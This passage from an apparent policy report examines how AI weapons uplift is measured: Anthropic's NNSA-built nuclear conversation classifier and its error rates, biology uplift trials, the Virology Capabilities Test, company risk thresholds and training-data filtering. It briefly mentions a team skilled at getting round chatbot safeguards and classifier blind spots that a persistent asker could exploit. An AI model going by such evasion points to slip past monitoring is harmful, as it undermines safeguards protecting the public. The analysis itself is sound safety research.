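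| True false-positive rate | Chance of a clean result on 80 harmless prompts | False flags per 100,000 conversations | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | all |
| 0.1% | 92% | 100 | about 9% |
| 1% | 45% | 1,000 | about 1% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 3,700 | about 0.3% |

A classifier with a false-positive rate of 1% would have passed the test with no errors almost half the time, yet about 99 in 100 of its flags on this imaginary traffic would be wrong. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 harmless prompts without an error. Synthetic prompts are easy to generate, so a bigger test seems possible, though NNSA's time for checking labels may have been the limit.

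The detection rate is more reliable because the test included a larger number of concerning prompts. If real requests resemble the invented ones, the classifier probably misses between 3% and 9% of the concerning ones. But Anthropic was running it on only part of Claude's traffic and did not publish the percentage. If it was a tenth, the chance of catching any one concerning conversation would drop from about 95% to under 10%. Someone who tried repeatedly would be more likely to be caught, unless they had found a way of asking that the classifier always missed.

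### False alarms in real conversations

In real use, the classifier soon produced false positives, which it had not done in the synthetic test. When news about the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second tool, hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together, and the wider context made it clear that they were harmless.

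Anthropic acknowledged that its invented prompts were clearly harmful or clearly harmless, while many real conversations fall in between. Even the 4% limit may therefore be too low, because it assumes that the 80 harmless prompts were a fair sample of what harmless users write, and apparently they weren't. A second stage of review makes false alarms less of a problem, but someone still has to set the standard for dismissing a flag, and a lax standard would dismiss real cases too.

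Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know that the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of routine testing, and the classifier flagged them. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one way, because the testers weren't writing prompts for this classifier. But Anthropic did not say how many prompts there were, and staff who are trying to provoke a model may be more blatant than someone who wants to hide their intentions.

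To calculate a detection rate for real traffic, someone who can recognise a worrying nuclear question would also have to read a sample of the conversations that were not flagged. NNSA's staff have that expertise, but the privacy rule that made synthetic prompts necessary also prevents them from reading the conversations Anthropic holds.

### What the system cards report about Claude itself

All of these figures measure the filter. Even a perfect filter would not show whether Claude can help anyone build a weapon, and there is almost no public evidence on that question. In the Opus 4.5 card, from November 2025, Anthropic wrote that it runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and does not publish the results of NNSA's. It gave the subject five sentences, while in the same card it described ten biological evaluations, most of them with scores. Secrecy doesn't explain the whole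 gap, since Anthropic also ran no specific chemical evaluations internally and said that it prioritised biology.

When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.5, its thresholds still covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It concluded that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, for substantial help to state weapons programmes, but the evidence it discussed was biological. Amazon did much the same with Nova Premier. Unlike Amazon, Anthropic had nuclear specialists to consult, so its conclusion may have rested on good nuclear evidence that readers couldn't see.

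Even NNSA may not have measured uplift in the strict sense, since the published accounts describe red teaming and mention no control group. For its lower CBRN threshold, Anthropic measures success against what people could achieve with 2023 tools, but the card doesn't make clear whether NNSA used that baseline. The specialists could have confirmed that Claude answered sensitive questions correctly without learning how much those answers would help someone with a good library.

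The existence of the classifier does not show that NNSA found a serious risk. Anthropic presented it as a move from assessing risks to monitoring for them, and a cautious company might make that move even after a reassuring result if it expected later models to be more capable. The continued release of Claude models is also ambiguous, because safeguards might have been enough to deal with whatever NNSA found.

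The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Anthropic's account of its release decision. By May, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 listed chemical and biological weapons among the areas assessed under the company's safety policy but did not mention nuclear weapons. The omission fits the scope of the company's current thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, and is not evidence that the nuclear risk had gone away.

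### Can a model reveal what it never learned?

Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety engineering at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, is a prominent critic of how AI companies handle nuclear matters. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that a model trained on sensitive nuclear data would absorb that data, and potentially nuclear capabilities with it, and that attackers could then extract them. The same argument can be used to object to the NNSA tests. If Claude never saw sensitive data, it has no secrets for specialists to find or for the classifier to guard. Specialists who probe it and find nothing have then learned about its training data, but little about the danger of AI in this field.

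Public information about Claude's training mostly supports the premise. Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 on public web pages, non-public data from third parties, material from paid contractors, conversations that users had agreed to share, and data that it generated itself. Its web crawler does not enter password-protected pages. These sources are unlikely to include classified weapons data. Sensitive information about civilian nuclear plants is harder to rule out, because outsiders don't know what the third parties supplied.

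The partners' own statements suggest a reply. Wendin Smith, then a senior NNSA official, told Axios that national security required testing whether AI can generate outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks. Smith was referring to a model's outputs, which can go beyond its training data. Phillips, the Princeton student, and Morland, the magazine writer, had no classified documents either, and the government still tried to suppress what they had put together. Guerra and Khlaaf themselves also supply an argument against the objection. They stress that nuclear power plants and nuclear weapons require similar knowledge. Much of the literature on power plants is public, so a model trained on it already has some knowledge relevant to weapons.

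Another argument for the classifier is that a person who asks a chatbot for help with a bomb has revealed an interest in building one, whether or not Claude knows enough to help.

Chatbots' factual errors also matter for weapons risk. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a test of short factual questions on which GPT-4o and a Claude model both scored below 50%, though these are 2024 models and the result is weak evidence about current ones. An amateur who gets a weapon design from a chatbot can't tell which parts are wrong, and neither can an evaluator without clearance. Secrecy may therefore reduce the real uplift as well as making it hard to measure. It would protect less well against a government with its own physicists, who could check much of the answer.

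On balance, the objection is a good reason not to treat a clean result from 2024 as proof that AI poses no nuclear danger, but a much weaker reason not to test. Whether a model can work out secret facts from public ones is an empirical question that people without clearance can't answer. NNSA presumably knows the answer for the models it tested, and publishing it could settle much of the dispute, but if a model did succeed, a detailed account of how would be the hardest thing to release.

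Khlaaf has a separate complaint about who decides what is safe enough. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that experts should estimate risks and democratic institutions should decide which ones to accept. They contrast AI with nuclear power, for which the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Anthropic judged that its classifier, which missed about one concerning prompt in twenty, appeared to "strike the right balance". That may be a good balance, but no public body had set a target to compare it with.

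She has also objected to Anthropic's withholding of evidence about an unreleased model with security uses. In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she complains that the company gave no false-positive rates and that holding the model back kept experts from validating its claims. Anthropic did publish the nuclear classifier's false-positive rate, but outsiders still can't validate the classifier without the prompts.

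### Other companies and a presidential order

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. That is plausible for the filter, because conversations about weapons look much the same with any chatbot. The filter would not help with models whose weights are public, since people can run those on their own computers without a developer monitoring their conversations.

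Sharing the filter also doesn't solve the measurement problem. Another company could use the indicators without learning anything about how much its own model helps. NNSA would have to red-team that model, as it did Claude, to find out. OpenAI, like Anthropic, agreed in August 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute test its models for national security risks before release. OpenAI later partnered with the national laboratories on nuclear weapons security, but Guerra and Khlaaf discuss that partnership as a way for secrets to reach the company. Neither agreement amounts to adopting Anthropic's arrangement with NNSA.

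The arrangement also depends on the two sides staying on good terms. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The order allowed a six-month phase-out. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) noted that Claude was available throughout the Lawrence Livermore laboratory. In March an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

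The dispute was not about nuclear testing, but specialists must use a model to test it. If NNSA withdrew, Anthropic could keep running the classifier but would get no new indicators as models and users changed. Replacing the evaluations would be harder, since Anthropic was relying on NNSA for all of its nuclear testing as recently as November 2025.

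## Biology, where the literature is open but the harmful outcome cannot be tested

In 2023 the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, tested whether chatbots could help people plan a biological attack. Nobody on the project needed a security clearance, and Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) state explicitly in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* that they used no classified information. RAND's graders could judge the science of a plan as well as its logistics, whereas Amazon's nuclear exercise left out weapon design.

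Biology has more published evaluations than any other weapons field, largely because so much of it is public. Medicine and farming depend on biological research, so researchers publish most of what they learn. A model learns the subject from ordinary training text, unless its developer removes that text, and a control group can look it up. Universities, hospitals and companies employ thousands of people who can judge a laboratory plan, so an evaluator can hire graders without asking a government. Much harmless laboratory work also requires the same skills as dangerous work, so researchers can watch volunteers attempt the harmless work and measure what they produce.

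The public literature leaves out tacit knowledge, which matters a great deal in biology. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, treats skill as one of the main barriers to a biological weapon. Even with an open literature, evaluators have no lawful way to test the harmful outcome itself, so they have to infer the risk from a written plan, an exam answer or a harmless experiment.

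### A planning exercise with 2023 models

RAND set up 15 teams of three people, who played groups such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Twelve of the teams formed the main comparison. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and the other two also had one of two unnamed chatbots from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write an attack plan. Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), met to discuss their disagreements, and then scored them again.

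Each plan's final score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, which is the square root of their product. A plan with a 9 for operations and a 1 for biology gets 3, rather than the 5 an ordinary average would give. That seems right, because an attack fails if either half fails.

Plans written with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and plans written without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, so a gap at least that big would appear by chance about two times in three even if the chatbots made no difference. The exercise had only 12 teams, and the published figures imply a 95% range for the chatbots' effect from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so it could have missed a modest improvement. A chatbot that turned poor plans into workable ones would have shown up in the scores. No plan reached the part of the scale that RAND called satisfactory.

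Two of the other three teams knew little about biology or chatbots, and their plans came last and third from last. The third was skilled at getting round a chatbot's safeguards, and its plan scored highest of all 15. However, only four experts marked that plan, and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues also found from the chat logs that the team owed its biology score to careful reading of academic papers, with little help from the model.

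Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that such findings were better used to design later studies than treated as conclusive. That was fair, because one of the chatbots refused so many questions that the teams using it went back to searching the web, so the result partly reflected refusals. It also provides almost no evidence about current models.

### Two trials in real laboratories

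In the Los Alamos pilot, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a routine piece of genetic engineering on harmless bacteria. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five people with the chatbot finished, compared with one of the five without it. With so few people, this difference could be due to chance. If four of the ten were going to finish regardless of the chatbot, chance alone would put at least three of those four in the chatbot group about 26% of the time.

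Staff also helped people who got stuck. The researchers concluded that the task was too easy for a model to make much difference, because people without AI could mostly manage it with that help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial that their organisation, Active Site, ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off. Working with a harmless virus, they attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies to ask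 for.

Instruments did the marking by counting living cells, reading DNA and measuring how much virus each person had made. The only staff who knew which group a sample came from were two couriers, who took no part in the scoring. The error rate e, from the earlier example of a trial with wrong marks, would be close to zero here, and achieving that accuracy required no secret information.

Whether an instrument reading counted as a success or a failure still depended on a pass mark that someone had to choose. After the trial, but before anyone could see the results by group, the researchers cut the pass mark for the virus task to a fifth of its original level, to allow for limits in the materials they had supplied. They disclosed the change, and they could not have made it to favour either group.

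Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). On its own, this result is compatible with anything from models cutting the chance of success by three quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and a panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With a success rate as low as 6.6%, detecting a doubling would take about 320 people per group by the usual standard, roughly four times as many as the trial had.

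There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more of the model group than the control group got at least that far. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models therefore probably help somewhat, though they may not help at all, and they probably don't triple the chance of success.

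Several details may explain why the models did not help more. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong supplies, and novices could not tell. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, as one would expect if much of the knowledge novices lacked is easier to show than to write down. Over the eight weeks, people with models lost some confidence in them, while people without models became more convinced that they were missing out.

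### A larger gain on computer tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains in a study done entirely on computers. Researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio gave 57 novices problems from eight sets, some with fixed answers and some that required programming. Ten of the novices had no science background, and each answered many questions, alternating between working with language models and without them. The other 47 had scientific and programming experience, and each typically did one long task, either with models or without them. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

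Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with models, a gain of about 12 percentage points, or a ratio of roughly 3.5. The paper's headline is that they were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures). The effect is still large, and the 95% range for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) is well above 1, which would mean no effect.

On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with models also beat the experts, who had the internet but no AI. On questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, for example, the novices scored 41% and the experts 31%. Some of that lead may be due to time, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices were deliberately given ample time. Models working alone often scored higher still. On a molecular biology set, the best model scored 49%, while novices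 using models scored 25%.

One set, a long virology problem, showed no gain, with the control group scoring 58% and the model group 53%. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so participants had to read it but not search the literature for it. If they are right, much of what a model adds in an open field is finding and connecting published work, and a person who starts with the right paper needs that help less. The evidence is weak because participants' instructions accidentally lacked a section and the models refused some requests, but it fits the expectation that uplift is largest where facts are public and scattered.

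### Why the results differ

| Study | People | Models | Task and time | Ground truth | Without model | With model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 main teams of three | summer 2023 | attack plan, up to 80 hours each | opinions of eight experts | 3.52 out of 9 | 3.30 out of 9 |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 10 | ChatGPT o1 | one harmless experiment, about three days | instrument reading | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
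| Hong and colleagues | 153 | mid-2025 | laboratory tasks, 39 sessions of four hours | instrument readings | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | mid-2025 | computer tasks, up to 13 hours | reference answers | about 5% | about 17% |

Better models are an obvious explanation for why the later results differ from RAND's. They can't explain why the two big 2026 studies differ from each other, because those studies used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

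The type of task probably matters most. A participant in a written test can pass along a correct answer without understanding it, but in a laboratory they have to carry it out, and a correct answer doesn't help if they contaminate the sample. Laboratory work also exposes errors that a novice wouldn't notice on paper.

Extra time helps the control group too. Participants in the Active Site trial had up to 156 hours each, enough to watch many videos and learn from several failures. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. A high baseline also limits the possible ratio between the two groups' success rates. A 55% success rate can rise by a factor of at most 1.8, while a 5% baseline on a written test leaves room for a factor of 20.

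Marking has an effect in the same direction. On many of the written questions, only a completely correct answer earned credit, which kept the control group's scores very low.

Even so, the two results make more sense as measurements of different things than as estimates of a single quantity. Converted from odds, the computer study's range corresponds to multiplying accuracy by about 2.4 to 5.3, which barely overlaps with the laboratory trial's pooled range of 0.74 to 2.62. Models from mid-2025 gave novices a lot of knowledge but only a little practical ability.

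### The Virology Capabilities Test

One of the eight sets in the computer study was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio built and developers often cite. Each question describes a problem in a virology laboratory and asks what to do about it. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, aiming for problems that a web search would not solve. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used the test on a new model in November, notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and so measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. Of the full test's 279 questions, 172 need images, so a model that can only read text gets the other 107.

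Expert virologists with internet access score about 22% on questions in their own specialities, which sounds alarmingly low. Much of this comes from the format. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a candidate must pick out all the true ones to get any credit. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others. The expert's score is then q⁵, and

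q⁵ = 0.22 gives q ≈ 0.74

An expert who is right about three statements in four therefore scores 22%. Low scores could also mean that competent virologists disagree with the answer key, which is based on the question writers' experience. Still, novices with only the internet scored 5%, so the answers seem hard to look up. Novices with models scored 28%, and in 2025 the leading model alone outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the test.

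SecureBio could build such a test because it could find virologists who were free to write down what they knew, whereas Jake Hecla could draw only on unclassified information when he wrote OpenAI's nuclear questions.

### What question sets leave out

For the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, to see how much tests of this kind reveal about weapons risk. Question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg thought the VCT was the most informative of the common sets because it covers practical problems, while others resemble science quizzes. But models were quickly reaching the top of most of the published sets, and nobody knew what a high score implied about real danger.

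Their criticism is partly about physical skill. A multiple-choice question can't test whether someone has steady hands or would notice that a culture looks wrong. It also can't test whether they could get into a well-equipped laboratory without attracting attention. Ho and Berg thought neither objection was decisive, because virologists don't rank manual skill far above the other obstacles and many people already have access to laboratories.

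Ho and Berg also complained about the secrecy of the tests. In one of Anthropic's trials, the control group's baseline was 25% and the threshold for significant extra risk was a fivefold improvement. Taken literally, that requires a score of 125%. There may be a good explanation, such as a scale that goes above 100, but the company had published neither the scale nor the marking scheme. Outsiders therefore could not check the evaluation, even though the biology literature is open. Ho and Berg accepted that some details could help an attacker, but doubted that this explained everything left out.

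They still concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The tests made it hard to dismiss the possibility that the model could help an amateur make a weapon, though they did not show that it could.

SecureBio has answered this kind of criticism in general terms, without naming Epoch AI. In its essay, SecureBio accepts that a large laboratory trial is better evidence than a question set, and says only the Active Site trial has so far been large enough to qualify. But such a trial is expensive and starts to go out of date when the next models appear, perhaps two months later. SecureBio compares question sets to test-tube studies of a drug, which are cheaper than clinical trials and more informative than theory. It argues that people who reject question sets are demanding a standard of evidence that the field can't afford to meet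 for every new model.

Its most useful suggestion is to connect the two methods. Researchers could search the records of a laboratory trial for points where a model's bad advice misled participants, write questions about those points, and check whether newer models answer them correctly. If scores on these questions tracked success in the laboratory, developers could use them to test each new model cheaply and repeat the full trial only occasionally. The Active Site trial recorded its participants' chats, so such records exist. But a single trial can't establish the link, and this one is a poor starting point because almost everyone failed.

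SecureBio's argument that low scores can help rule out danger is also weaker now for the strongest models, because they outscored the human experts on the VCT in 2025.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the company's documents, a model crosses this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and Anthropic describes the capability at this threshold as functionally replacing the rare expert talent that limits their development.

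Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company documents, the old version covered assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new one requires that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on its face it also raises the bar, because a model could greatly help a team of experts without being able to replace the best of them.

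Since then, Anthropic has repeatedly placed its strongest models between the two thresholds. In June it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and called the second finding "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about the thresholds for Claude Opus 5 in July and, "with some uncertainty", for Mythos 5.1 in September. In November it found that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either.

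The verdicts affect who can use which product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

In practice the company also takes precautions before a model clearly crosses a threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* therefore proposes adding steps between CB-1 and CB-2, based on which obstacles a model has removed. Evaluators could then test whether a model removes a single obstacle, which is easier than testing for "replacing an expert".

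### Marking a weapon that nobody has made

For a known weapon, specialists know where attempts go wrong, and an evaluator can write questions about those points. A novel weapon has no such record, so even in an open field, evaluators have no known answers to score a model against. Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, reflects this difference, listing several automated evaluations for CB-1 and one for CB-2.

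The company has instead relied mostly on small groups of human experts, as MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for the newest model. Teams had 16 hours to produce a research report with the model's help. One scenario was about viruses that infect bacteria and the other was about rare-earth elements, so both look like harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report from this model or any earlier one scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

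The model saved experts far more time than its predecessor did, but its plans were still poor. The system card attributes this to the model's judgment, because it overestimated how new an idea was and cited papers that were only loosely relevant. The verdict looks reasonable if CB-2 is about replacing the best specialists, since feasibility is then the better measure. If CB-2 were still about assisting a capable team, the time saved would deserve more weight.

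Both numbers are also forecasts, because the graders were estimating whether an untried idea would work, and experts can misjudge unfamiliar ideas in either direction. Most participants (27 of the 32 across the two scenarios) said they could not have finished in time without the model, but that is an opinion too. The Active Site trial showed that people's confidence in a model can change a lot after a few weeks of use.

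If a problem is harmless, evaluators can test a solution by building it. For example, they could build a new virus that infects only bacteria and see whether it works. This would take much longer than marking a report, and it would still be only a proxy for testing the harmful outcome.

Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major system cards, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed the line. He complained that Anthropic had not said what score would have crossed it, and he was not convinced that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. The first problem is easy to fix, but the second is much harder because graders would have to recognise a good idea that nobody has had before.

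### Novices or experts

People who worry about AI and biology disagree about whose uplift matters more. The case for novices is mainly about numbers. Let N be the size of a group, i the share of it who would attempt an attack, and Δ the amount by which a model raises each attempt's chance of success. Then

extra successful attacks = N × i × Δ

Suppose there are 100 million adults without training and 100,000 trained biologists, and i is the same for both groups. The biologists then account for more of the added risk only if the model helps each of them more than 1,000 times as much, in percentage points, as it helps each untrained adult.

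Making a weapon takes many steps, and if novices still fail at one of them, Δ is zero however many novices there are. An expert who is stuck on a single step may need only a little help. Experts can also ask better questions and spot wrong answers, which Hong and colleagues think may be why trained researchers have benefited more from AI than the novices in their study did. On this view, by the time a trial of undergraduates shows a clear effect, people with training will have had the benefit for a while.

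Past attacks give the expert side some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with scientific degrees, but its biological attacks failed because it did not understand the organism it was using. US investigators blamed the deadly 2001 letter attacks on a government biodefence scientist. SecureBio guesses in an essay that the first people to cause harm this way will already be almost capable of it, and that it will be hard to prove afterwards that AI made the difference.

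In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support weapons development. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, adds that state-backed research groups were among them. This shows that trained people bring such work to chatbots, but not that they outnumber novices, because a scientist's detailed questions are easier to recognise as dangerous than a beginner's vague ones, and research that could support a weapon often has a peaceful purpose.

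Both laboratory trials recruited novices, partly because novices are easier to study. Their skills are roughly similar, so a random split produces two similar groups. Experts range from new postdoctoral researchers to professors with 20 years' experience, and the differences between them could easily obscure the effect of a model. A better design for experts would have each person do two matched tasks in random order, one with the model and one without, and compare that person's two results. This would need fewer people, and the open literature contains plenty of harmless tasks hard enough to test experts.

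## Withholding biology text from a model's training

The biology studies assume that models learned the subject from its open literature. The most direct way to check is to train a model twice, once with that literature and once without it, and compare the results. *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at the non-profit group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, did this in August 2025. Companies use data filtering, the removal of selected text before training, as a safeguard, but it can also be used to test where a model's abilities come from.

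### The same model with and without the papers

The researchers searched the training data for documents containing at least two technical terms from a list drawn from about 24,000 documents on dual-use biology. Their stricter filter removed every match, or 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version applied a second classifier to the matches in the final phase and kept those classified as harmless. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that all the models trained on the same amount.

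The obvious test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. However, always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test. The unfiltered model scored only about 50%, so the raw scores could have reflected test-taking tricks as much as knowledge of biology. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options side by side.

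On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also scored below the unfiltered model on the cleaned-up multiple-choice questions. The researchers saw no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading and other subjects. In their blog post on *Deep Ignorance*, they wrote that they were surprised that removing about a tenth of the data did so little damage. They added that filtering too little now seemed a more common problem than filtering too much.

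Earlier attempts to filter out toxic language had worked less well. The researchers suspect this is because scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness from almost any text. If they are right, filtering should remove particular facts and leave general scientific reasoning mostly intact.

Filtering left reading comprehension intact. The researchers wrote 1,000 more questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract, and the filtered models answered well when given it. A model that can search the web could find many of the same papers, so filtering its training data may not keep that knowledge from it for long. *Deep Ignorance* replies that a person could run the same search, which would leave the model little to add. That conclusion seems hasty, because finding and connecting papers was probably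 much of what models contributed in Zhang and colleagues' computer study. The *Deep Ignorance* experiment gave each model the right abstract, so it did not test whether the models could find the papers themselves.

### Other filters and other sizes

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on all four types of CBRN weapon and got a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction, because guessing alone would score 25% and the filter removed 2.9 of the remaining 8.7 points. Suppose the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options. Then

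accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

which gives k ≈ 11.6% without the filter and 7.7% with it. The unfiltered model knew so few of the answers that even a perfect filter could not have lowered its score by much.

The difficulty of building the filter may be the more useful finding. Chen and colleagues had no labelled examples of dangerous documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. The classifier that did best on these invented documents was poor at identifying real ones. When they added it to the filter as a second check, the model's CBRN score went up slightly. They suspect that real training documents differ from the invented ones. The same kind of mismatch caused problems when Anthropic moved its nuclear classifier from synthetic prompts to real conversations.

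A later study, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), tested how the effect of filtering changes as models grow. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, removing either individual tokens or whole documents. At the largest size, a model trained without the medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

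Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend up to 5 billion parameters. Their filtered models were trained on virology text but not on text about cybersecurity, nuclear physics or one programming language. They suggest that small models mostly learn how language works, which any text can teach, while larger models also learn the specialist content. However, they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes and have not tested whether the trend continues in frontier models.

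Rathi and Radford's filtered models got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones, so the gap widened. The risk of misuse depends on how much the filtered model can do, which may be quite a lot even when the gap is wide.

Filters also miss some of the text they are meant to remove. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English web pages, learned some basic French from the occasional French sentences on those pages. They warn that models that learn efficiently might learn a removed subject from only a few overlooked passages. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training data, which left unlabelled specialist text in the training set, the filtered models did as well on the forbidden subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training.

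### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card (August 2025) gave an unusually specific account of data filtering for two models with public weights. OpenAI had filtered their training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o. Its more recent statements are vaguer. The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions filtering and gives personal information as the only example. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". OpenAI may well still be removing hazardous biology, but these descriptions don't show whether it is.

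In April 2026 Meta said that the protections on its Muse Spark model start with filtering its training data. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the model still probably reached the company's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons before Meta applied other safeguards. It scored 88.4% on WMDP-Bio, about the same as GPT-5.4 and slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta may have removed only a small amount of very dangerous text, most of it irrelevant to the test's questions, or the filter may have missed a lot, or the model may have worked out answers it had never read. Training an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data would help to separate these explanations, but it would be very expensive at that size.

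Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that the big companies can afford such experiments. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," she said. She thinks they keep quiet about training data because of competition and copyright. As a result, outsiders can't find out which parts of the published biology literature a commercial model was trained on.

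### Restricting the data itself

A developer's filter protects only that developer's models. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a *Science* article, proposes that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data, keep almost everything else open, and review the restrictions regularly. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework of this kind, which would treat the data somewhat like health records. *Bioinfohazards*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Jassi Pannu, one of the proposers, describes levels from 0 to 4, modelled on laboratory safety levels, and estimates that the controls would cover about 1% of biological data.

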